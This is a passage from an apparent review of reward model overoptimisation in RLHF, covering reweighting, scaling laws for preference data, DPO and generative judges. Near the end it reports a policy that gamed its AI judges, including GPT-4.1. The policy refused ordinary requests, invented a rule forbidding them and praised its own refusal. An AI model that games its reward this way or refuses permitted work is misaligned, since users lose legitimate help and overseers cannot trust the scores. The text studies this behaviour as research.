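Wolf and colleagues' design answers how best to use new labels. Ackermann and colleagues asked how much of the benefit a developer could get without buying any. Their method retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write. In principle, each pair's loss is multiplied by

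w = π(y_preferred|x) π(y_rejected|x) / (π_SFT(y_preferred|x) π_SFT(y_rejected|x)),

where π is the current policy. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair's weight is 1.5. With enough data, the weighted average loss matches the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy.

For long responses these ratios become extreme, and a handful of pairs would dominate the training. The researchers therefore limited each ratio to at most 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. This makes the correction very light, since no pair can have a weight above 1.003, and a pair whose probability has fallen by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ still has a weight of about 0.9. The proof that the method finds the right reward model applies to the full weights, not to these modified ones.

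Training ran in stages of 100,000 responses, with a reweighted reward model after each stage. The KL penalty penalised the policy for moving away from its state at the start of the current stage, instead of from the SFT policy. The gold model was again Skywork, and the figures below are the percentages of responses that it scored higher than the reference response. Ordinary training used PPO, except for the 6.9-billion-parameter policy, which used GRPO, an algorithm closely related to Dr. GRPO.

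| Task and policy | Starting policy | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

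The gains are large on summarisation and small on AlpacaFarm's general instructions. Only the first row averages results from more than one seed; it uses three. In a longer single-seed run with Pythia 1B, the win rate rose from 71.7% after three stages to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five, so this method levels off too. It took about a fifth more computing time than ordinary PPO.

Much of the improvement may come from moving the KL penalty's reference point rather than from the reweighting. In a single-seed test, ordinary PPO reached 59.6% and the full three-stage method reached 71.7%. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model achieved about two-thirds of that gain, reaching 67.5%. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method did. The comparisons don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so it isn't clear whether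 the weights or the retraining produced the rest of the gain.

Retraining more often made the results worse. Stages of 100,000 responses gave a better gold score than shorter ones, both at the end of training and at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues' formula would favour shorter stages, but it assumes fresh data each time. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that shorter stages do worse because the value function is reset at every stage and needs time to become accurate again.

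In another experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano replaced Skywork as the gold model, labelling the comparisons and judging the final summaries. Ordinary PPO won 57.0% of comparisons with the reference summaries, two-stage training won 62.9% and three-stage training won 70.4%, so the benefit doesn't depend on Skywork's particular preferences. But because GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the labels and the verdicts, the test can't reveal errors in that model's judgement.

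Reweighting also can't add information about responses that the starting policy never wrote, so the old comparisons contain no label for any new trick the policy discovers. The method in Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, has a similar limit. It updates a small part of the reward model at every training step, using the policy's internal representations as an extra input and treating the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as the preferred and rejected ones. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, by 5.2% to 8.0%. But if the reward model overrates a response, the update treats that mistake as a correct label.

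### When retraining makes things worse

Retraining on new labels doesn't guarantee a better reward model. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy's behaviour determines the next reward model's training data. If the policy exploits an error, its responses cluster in one region of the response space, and retraining on them can preserve the error.

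In a small simulation with a known true reward, the policy first moved towards the best action and then drifted away, even though the reward model kept receiving correct scores. This happened mainly when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. The straight-line model of length has the same weakness, because it can fit only responses close to those the policy currently produces.

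Their remedy adjusts each response's score to account for how training on that response would change the reward model. A score that drops after retraining was probably too high, so the method lowers it further. They tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy for 500 iterations, with another language model supplying the preferences. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, a judge model preferred the adjusted policy's answer 242 times and the ordinary retrained policy's 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that used the true preferences when choosing responses won 440 to 256, but a developer wouldn't have those preferences. Both tests compare ways of retraining, so they don't show that ordinary retraining made the Llama policy worse than it was at the start.

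*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that when a reward model received simple updates throughout the training of another 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, its accuracy soon fell towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained against a frozen reward model. Updates helped only with an added balancing step. Wolf and colleagues instead trained each round's reward model afresh from the same pretrained model, which may partly explain why their later reward models improved.

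## How much optimisation a given amount of preference data supports

New labels cost money, so developers need to know how far they can optimise a policy with the comparisons they already have. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons allow more optimisation, but the coefficients they fitted followed no clean trend with dataset size. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) identifies two ways more data can help, by improving the reward model's fit and by bringing the training data closer to the policy's responses. It doesn't derive a rule for how many labels a given amount of optimisation needs.

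In September 2026, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT proposed a rule for how much optimisation a given amount of preference data supports, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Under this rule, the gain in gold score is at most roughly the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They derived the rule from a simplified model and then tested it.

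### A model with independent rewards

The model starts with a long list of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is admissible, meaning that it is a candidate answer, with probability p. The dataset contains M comparisons between pairs of responses, and the pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of which prompt will come up.

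The starting policy chooses responses independently of their rewards, so its average reward is μ. The optimised policy uses the comparisons and the prompt to choose an admissible response, within a budget K on its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain, Δ, is the optimised policy's average gold reward minus μ.

Because the rewards in this model are independent, the comparisons give no information about responses they don't include. Real reward models can generalise from one response to another. This model represents that only loosely, through p, with a larger p making each comparison useful for more prompts.

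### Two limits on the gain

The first limit comes from the KL budget. A standard inequality relates the average of any quantity f under two distributions, P and Q:

average of f under P ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log(average of e^f under Q).

Let P be the optimised policy, Q the starting policy and f = t(R − μ), where R is the chosen response's gold reward and t is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so under Q the reward is just a normal draw, and the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes

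tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). This ceiling holds even for a perfect reward model. High-reward responses are rare under the starting policy, and making them common increases the KL divergence from that policy.

The second limit comes from the data, because M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses. Any other response has an expected reward of μ, so choosing it adds nothing on average. The gain must therefore come from responses that are both admissible and in the dataset, and on average there are at most 2pM of these.

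Suppose the policy could see the exact rewards of these responses. Its gain would be at most the average of Z, where Z is how far the best of them exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Since e^(tZ) can't exceed 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R−μ)) over these responses,

average of e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM·e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).

The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so taking logarithms gives

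t·(average of Z) ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2.

This has the same form as the first limit, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Both limits apply at once, so

Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second limit grows slowly because doubling an already large number of normal draws makes the best draw only a little better. The table shows the second limit for two values of p and the KL divergence at which the two limits are equal.

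| Comparisons | Limits equal at, p = 1 | Largest gain, p = 1 | Limits equal at, p = 0.001 | Largest gain, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 nats | 3.8σ | 0.8 nats | 1.3σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5σ | 3.0 nats | 2.5σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.2σ | 6.4 nats | 3.6σ |

Moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit once the KL passes the value in the table. When 2pM is large, ten times as many comparisons raise that value by about 2.3 nats. The KL of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so n can grow roughly in proportion to M.

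### Can a policy reach the limit?

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a well-chosen dataset comes close to the upper limit. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, instead of spreading M comparisons over 2M responses. With 300,000 comparisons, this covers 774 responses and gives their complete ranking. The policy then draws a random subset of about e^K admissible responses from the ranking and picks the best, which uses at most K nats. If every response is admissible and K is 5, the subset has 148 responses, and the best of these is on average about 2.6σ above the mean, compared with an upper limit of 3.2σ.

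The ranking covers √(2M) responses instead of 2M, which halves the logarithm of that number. For large budgets, the guaranteed gain is therefore within a factor of √2 of the upper limit.

With noisy labels, the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they won. The loss from ranking errors approaches zero as the dataset grows, but the proof's bound on this loss is very loose. If the label noise is on the same scale as σ, the bound at 300,000 comparisons is about 32,000σ, which is too large to be useful.

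The upper limit also holds for non-normal rewards whose distributions have thin enough tails, because both halves of the proof assume only that the average of e^(t(R−μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved the KL half for such distributions. The guaranteed gain, however, depends on the normal distribution's upper tail. When Aouad and colleagues plotted real gold scores for four prompts, all four distributions were skewed towards low scores.

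### Testing the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The prompts came from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and about a third involved coding. For each of 1,000 training prompts, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses, which the researchers divided into 300 separate pairs for the gold model to label. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the largest had 300,000 from all 1,000.

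The researchers tested each proxy on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. They used the pooled estimator to calculate the gold score for best-of-n up to n = 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest gain at any n. They also tried exponential reweighting, which gives each of the 8,192 responses a probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is its proxy score and β is the KL penalty weight. This applies the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy to the sampled responses.

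For the noisy datasets, they drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

They then fitted the formula a + b·f(M) to the peak gains of ten proxies trained on different amounts of data, trying four choices of f. The table shows R², the share of the variation in peak gain that each choice explains.

| Proxy and labels | Optimiser | √log M | log M | √M | M |
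|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, clean | Reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, clean | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The abstract's range of 97% to 99% for √log M covers only the clean labels. With noisy labels, R² was between 0.947 and 0.963.

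The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by another 40% would take about 63 billion comparisons. (The gain itself need not rise by 40%, because the fitted formula has an intercept, a, that the theory lacks.)

The last tenfold increase, from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √log M by 11%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of open reward models, estimates that each human-annotated pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At those prices, the extra 270,000 comparisons would cost between $27,000 and $189,000.

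### Is it log M or its square root?

For the smallest proxy, log M fits about as well as √log M, and slightly better with noisy labels, but the researchers' statistical tests found no significant difference between the two. The tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

The two formulas are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. If both curves pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the largest gap between them is only about 4% of the total rise. Even at a billion comparisons, √log M predicts about 2.0 times the rise seen in the experiment, and log M predicts about 2.3 times. The difference hardly matters to a developer deciding how much data to buy, but the similarity weakens the experiment as evidence for the theory, which predicts √log M.

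### More comparisons also meant more prompts

The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the amount and variety of data grew together. Either could have produced the gains.

An earlier paper, *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 maths questions. One set of runs used every question and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. Another kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions. At the same dataset size, more questions gave better best-of-n results than more solutions per question. If that also holds for general prompts, 300,000 comparisons from a handful of prompts would support less optimisation than the fitted curve predicts.

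The quality of the comparisons also matters. The Skywork developers added 12 million uncurated pairs to their initial data and saw almost no improvement. But with only 290,000 pairs from a curated dataset, they trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model that outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The amount of training also grew with M. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the proxy got one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Gao and colleagues found that extra passes through the same comparisons didn't help. This suggests that the number of updates isn't the main cause, but they used different models and a different gold model.

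### Why the theory fits better than it should

Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain in this experiment. None of the test responses appeared in a training comparison, so in the model each would have an expected reward of μ.

The prediction would still have failed if tested on the training responses, because each of them appeared in only one comparison. With independent rewards, winning one comparison raises a response's expected reward by σ/√π, or 0.56σ. A policy that always picked a winner would gain only this much on average, however many separate pairs the dataset contained.

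The proxies must therefore have learned general features of good answers, which the theory rules out by assuming that rewards are independent. The theory suggested a formula that fits well, but the gains in the experiment came from those general features. The experiment supports at most the analogy that Aouad and colleagues draw when they describe reward optimisation as "analogous to a surprisingly simple selection task".

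### Using the rule in practice

The researchers found each peak from gold scores, which a real project doesn't have. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, a method for finding the best n, but this method also needs responses scored by the true reward.

The theory gives a budget that doesn't require gold scores, K = log(1 + 2pM), but a developer would have to know p, which describes an imaginary list of responses. The published fits also cover only the height of the peak. To set a budget, a developer would need to know whether the KL divergence at the peak grows with log M, and the fits don't test this.

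Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies. They used best-of-n and exponential reweighting, which choose among responses the starting policy has already generated. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence for a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to it on both tasks, but PPO and GRPO fell well short, even after an extensive search for good settings. A trained policy would therefore probably gain less at a given KL than the policies Aouad and colleagues tested. They list policy training and human preferences as future work.

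### A ceiling, but no decline

The proof that a policy can come close to the limit uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its posterior mean, i.e. its expected gold reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, a policy that uses only the comparisons and the prompt has an average proxy score equal to its average gold reward, however hard it optimises. As K increases, the gold score levels off but never falls.

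Aouad and colleagues' theorem gives only an upper bound on the gain, so it doesn't show that the policy risks overoptimising if K grows faster than log(pM), as they warn. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, explains that real proxies fall short of the ideal because posterior means are often infeasible to compute and are reliable only if the truth is among the possibilities considered. An ordinary reward model may give an unfamiliar response a high score, whereas the posterior mean in this setting would be μ.

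How good the starting policy is compared with the alternatives also matters. Here an unfamiliar response is on average exactly as good as the starting policy's. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar model in which most outcomes are far worse than the starting point. It proves that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimises a fixed proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. An agent with the right amount of capability does better than the starting point in this model.

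In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) derive a guarantee for best-of-n that gets worse as n grows. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as under the starting policy, so the mean squared error on the chosen responses is at most nε², and the typical error is at most ε√n. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.1, this limit is 0.5 at n = 25 and 1 at n = 100, where it guarantees nothing. In the worst cases they construct, the loss grows at about this rate. They warn that it may be impossible in practice to tell when n is too large, especially for an individual prompt.

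The value of n that balances this loss against the benefit of more samples is proportional to (1/ε)^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. If ε² falls in proportion to 1/M, as it does in many simple statistical problems, then n can grow with the cube root of M. The KL budget would still grow with log M, but ten times as many comparisons would add only about 0.8 nats instead of 2.3. Measuring both the height of each peak and the KL divergence where it occurs would help show which estimate is more accurate.

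## Direct preference optimisation and generative reward models

Nearly all the experiments so far used a separate reward model that gives each response a number. Two newer methods do not, but policies trained with either can still overoptimise. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A generative reward model is a language model that generates a judgement of a pair of responses as text.

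### The reward implied by a policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which makes each response's probability proportional to π_SFT(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward, which depends on how much more or less likely the policy makes each response than the starting policy did. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the implied reward into the ordinary reward model loss gives the DPO loss:

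−log σ(β log(π(y_preferred|x) / π_SFT(y_preferred|x)) − β log(π(y_rejected|x) / π_SFT(y_rejected|x))).

If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, their implied rewards are 0.07 and −0.07, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. For the preferred response to lead by one point of implied reward, its odds against the rejected one must rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At a β of 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰⁰. A smaller β therefore drives the policy further from its starting point, just as a weaker KL penalty does in PPO.

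Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the implied reward ranks in the wrong order. A pair ranked in the wrong order by two points gets a weight of 0.88, and one ranked in the right order by two points gets 0.12.

DPO takes much less compute than PPO because the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. But in a dialogue experiment the DPO policy's win rate fell slightly during training, and Rafailov and colleagues asked whether this was overoptimisation.

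### Decline within one pass through the data

A year later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two related methods, SLiC and IPO. All three use x, the implied reward of the preferred response minus that of the other response, but each applies a different loss function to it.

| Method | Loss | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(x) | Always pushes for a larger lead |
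| SLiC | max(0, 1 − x) | Stops pushing once the lead reaches 1 |
| IPO | (x − 1)² | Pulls the lead back if it exceeds 1 |

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to write Reddit summaries. They trained each model on 92,000 comparisons with each of the three methods and seven values of β, for a total of 63 runs. GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting summaries with the dataset's summaries for 256 held-out posts. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points at this sample size, and each configuration had only one seed, so the pattern across runs is stronger evidence than any single win rate.

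With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting policy grew. IPO was the least prone to this, and it moved the policy less at the same β. The policies with the loosest constraints did best after about a quarter of the comparisons, then declined for the rest of the epoch as their KL divergence kept growing. Repeated passes over the same data therefore can't explain the decline. Similar curves appeared for DPO and SLiC with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogues.

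Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well. Their best-of-n formula is also a quadratic in d, so the fit doesn't show that directly trained policies follow the PPO curve in particular.

DPO has no separate proxy score to monitor, and the available substitutes were poor predictors of win rate. Among policies of the same size, a policy's win rate had no clear relationship to how accurately its implied reward predicted held-out comparisons. The training loss was no more informative. Correcting for the policies' tendency to write longer summaries changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but they still overoptimised.

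### Responses that no comparison covers

During PPO training, the policy comes to exploit the reward model's errors by generating responses that score too high. A DPO policy generates no responses during training, so its errors must arise another way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* attributes them to how little the loss constrains the policy.

In its smallest example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset contains two comparisons between A and B, one won by each. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probabilities, the loss is lowest whenever the new policy also gives them equal probabilities. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and C the other 98%, although the dataset contains no information about C.

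Real datasets leave out almost every possible response. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and repeated DPO runs moved it to different sequences. In language models, DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. Some of this decrease seems necessary, because win rates at first rose as the preferred responses became less likely. But the probability taken from these responses has to go to others, and the DPO loss has no term for the quality of those others.

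Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why the KL penalty that DPO is supposed to contain doesn't prevent this. Let ρ be the lead in implied reward divided by β. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − (β/2) · (average of ρ) + (β²/8) · (average of ρ²).

The middle term favours the preferred responses, and the last term restrains the policy. If the pairs come from the current policy, the last term pushes the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty would. If they come from a fixed dataset, it restrains only the kinds of response in that dataset, so it stops working properly as the policy moves away from them.

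The researchers tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on Reddit summaries, using a gold reward model to label the pairs and judge the results. At a β of 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then fell. They then multiplied each pair's loss by the ratio that Ackermann and colleagues used to reweight old comparisons, capped at a maximum value. With this change, policies stayed at a distance d of about 5.5, or 30 nats, and their win rate did not decline. One reason is that the dataset's responses become less likely under the new policy, so their weights shrink and training slows almost to a stop. The method therefore works somewhat like early stopping, but it does not need gold scores to decide when to stop.

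A more direct solution is to collect new pairs from the policy as it changes, called online training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared online training with training on a fixed dataset, using a gold preference model and four datasets. In both cases, performance rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Online training usually gave better results at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on every task.

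### Judges that write a verdict

Online training needs a way to label the new pairs, and a generative reward model can do this. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested whether a judge that reasons before its verdict trains a better policy than one that gives only the verdict. They chose creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right. All the judges and policies in the main experiments came from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models.

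The original preferences came from LitBench, a dataset of pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt, in which the story with more votes counts as better. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 of these pairs to pick the better story without reasoning. This model, the gold judge, agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. The researchers then used it to label about 22,000 other pairs of human-written stories, and trained proxy judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those labels.

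At each size they made two kinds of proxy:

- A verdict-only judge reads the prompt and both stories and answers A or B. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, so these judges learned to imitate the gold verdict directly.
- A reasoning judge writes out its thinking before answering. The researchers trained these judges with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for reaching the gold verdict whatever reasoning came before it.

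The two kinds therefore differ in training as well as format, and the experiment can't separate the effects. The researchers used GRPO because teaching the judge to imitate a larger model's reasoning helped only a little. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 60.0% of pairs before training, 64.7% after imitation and 83.2% with GRPO.

The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step of online DPO, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The proxy judged each pair in both orders, and the training program discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. Most runs lasted about 460 steps, with β = 0.02.

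Every ten steps, the researchers saved the policy's stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold judge compared stories from different policies and stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

On human-written stories, reasoning judges of every size agreed with the gold judge more often than verdict-only judges did. But policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. A positive lead in the table favours the verdict-only judge.

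| Policy | Judge | Lead in peak gold rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 67%. Five of the intervals exclude zero, but the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the gold judge's recorded comparisons. Each setting had one run per kind of judge, so the intervals don't show how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training.

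Some policies trained with reasoning judges clearly overoptimised. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460. Its gold rating fell from 803 to 501 over the same steps, so the gold judge would be expected to prefer the step-320 version's stories about 85% of the time. (Each judge's ratings have their own scale, so only changes within one judge's ratings are meaningful.) Across the eight settings, policies ended an average of 130 points below their peak with reasoning judges and 60 points below with verdict-only judges.

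By step 460, this policy was rated slightly below one trained with an untrained reasoning judge, which had reached 542. Training the judge had raised the policy's peak rating but slightly lowered its final rating.

The same reversal appeared between checkpoints of a single judge. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps and used the checkpoints to train policies. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step checkpoint trained a better policy than the 300-step one. Both checkpoints are the same size and learned from the same labels by the same method, so the differences between the two kinds of judge do not confound this comparison. However, the experiment used only one judge, and its policies trained on 40,000 prompts instead of the usual 90,000.

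Two judges with the same accuracy can affect a policy differently because some mistakes matter more than others. How much a wrong label changes the DPO update depends on the pair. The judges label pairs the policy has just written, whereas the accuracy test uses human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues suggest that GRPO may also have taught the judges reasoning that reaches the right verdict on human-written stories but fails on a policy's, though they did not test this explanation.

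### Larger judges and weaker penalties

Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. The table shows the average of the five highest gold ratings in each run with a 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Judge size | Verdict-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |

With a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge, the average was 1,467. The reasoning judges' ratings rose less steadily, and the 8-billion-parameter one trained a slightly better policy than the 14-billion-parameter one. In a formula fitted to all 16 runs, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points for verdict-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. The grid of runs was small, so the formula may not hold for larger judges.

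The researchers also varied β from 0.1 down to 0.002, using verdict-only judges. The smallest value gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122, compared with about 378 for the largest. The trend wasn't perfectly regular, as 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. In the 2024 summarisation experiments, the policies with the loosest constraints declined early. Both results can be right, because online DPO keeps getting labels for the policy's latest responses, while the 2024 policies had only a fixed dataset. The β experiment also stopped at step 260, and its best value was the lowest one tested, so it doesn't show how weak the constraint can safely become.

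### Does the gold judge favour its own kind?

The researchers trained the gold judge from a Qwen3 model by supervised fine-tuning to give verdicts without reasoning. The verdict-only proxies share all three features, while the reasoning judges share only the model family. If the gold judge and the verdict-only proxies make similar mistakes on unfamiliar stories, a policy that exploits those mistakes will get a high gold rating.

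Raychev and colleagues describe one way this could happen. As a policy's stories become less like the human-written ones, fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of the models they started from. They propose comparing the gold judge with its original 32-billion-parameter model on stories from early and late in training, but they haven't run this test. The gold judge's 79% agreement with Reddit votes doesn't show whether this happens, because it covers only human-written stories.

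A different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared the best stories from two settings with a 4-billion-parameter policy. It preferred the policy trained with the verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. It preferred that policy in 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The gold ratings in those two settings imply about 60 wins out of 80, well above the interval. The gold judge therefore probably overstates any advantage of the verdict-only policies. The larger model is not very independent either, because it comes from the same family and also answered without reasoning.

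The stories are another reason for doubt. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's best point began with the same line. A judge that is given two stories for one prompt can't detect this repetition across prompts, but a regular user of the policy would soon notice it.

### A gold judge that reasons

Seven months earlier, Liu, Yu and colleagues had found the opposite ranking with a gold judge that reasons (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to general instructions from 0 to 9. Their proxies were again Qwen3 models, with or without reasoning, and they trained three policies for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO.

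Every policy trained with a judge that gave only a score eventually overoptimised. Its score from the training judge rose, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while its gold score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even a judge with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 billion or 8 billion parameters kept improving under the gold judge and eventually reached very high scores.

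The two studies may have reached different results because their judges learned to reason differently. Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. When they used reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies trained against the judges overoptimised just as they did with score-only judges. Yet skipping the imitation only lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 85.9 to 85.1, where 100 is perfect agreement. Giving a score-only judge a list of criteria written by the gold judge raised its agreement to 89.7, but the policies trained against it also overoptimised.

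In both studies, the judges that did best were those trained to be most like the gold judge, giving only verdicts when it gave only verdicts and imitating its reasoning when it gave reasoning. They may have learned more of the gold judge's criteria, or more of its weaknesses.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it had certainly learned some of the weaknesses. The Llama policy with the high gold scores refused ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added text praising its own refusal. The researchers found this pattern throughout the more than 100 responses they checked by hand. They had already warned the gold judge about manipulation in its instructions, and further changes aimed at this trick didn't stop it from working.

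The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 to compare responses, the policy beat the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time. A high score from a second AI judge can therefore come from the same exploit, though in this case reading a few responses was enough to reveal it.

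## Does a larger policy overoptimise more?

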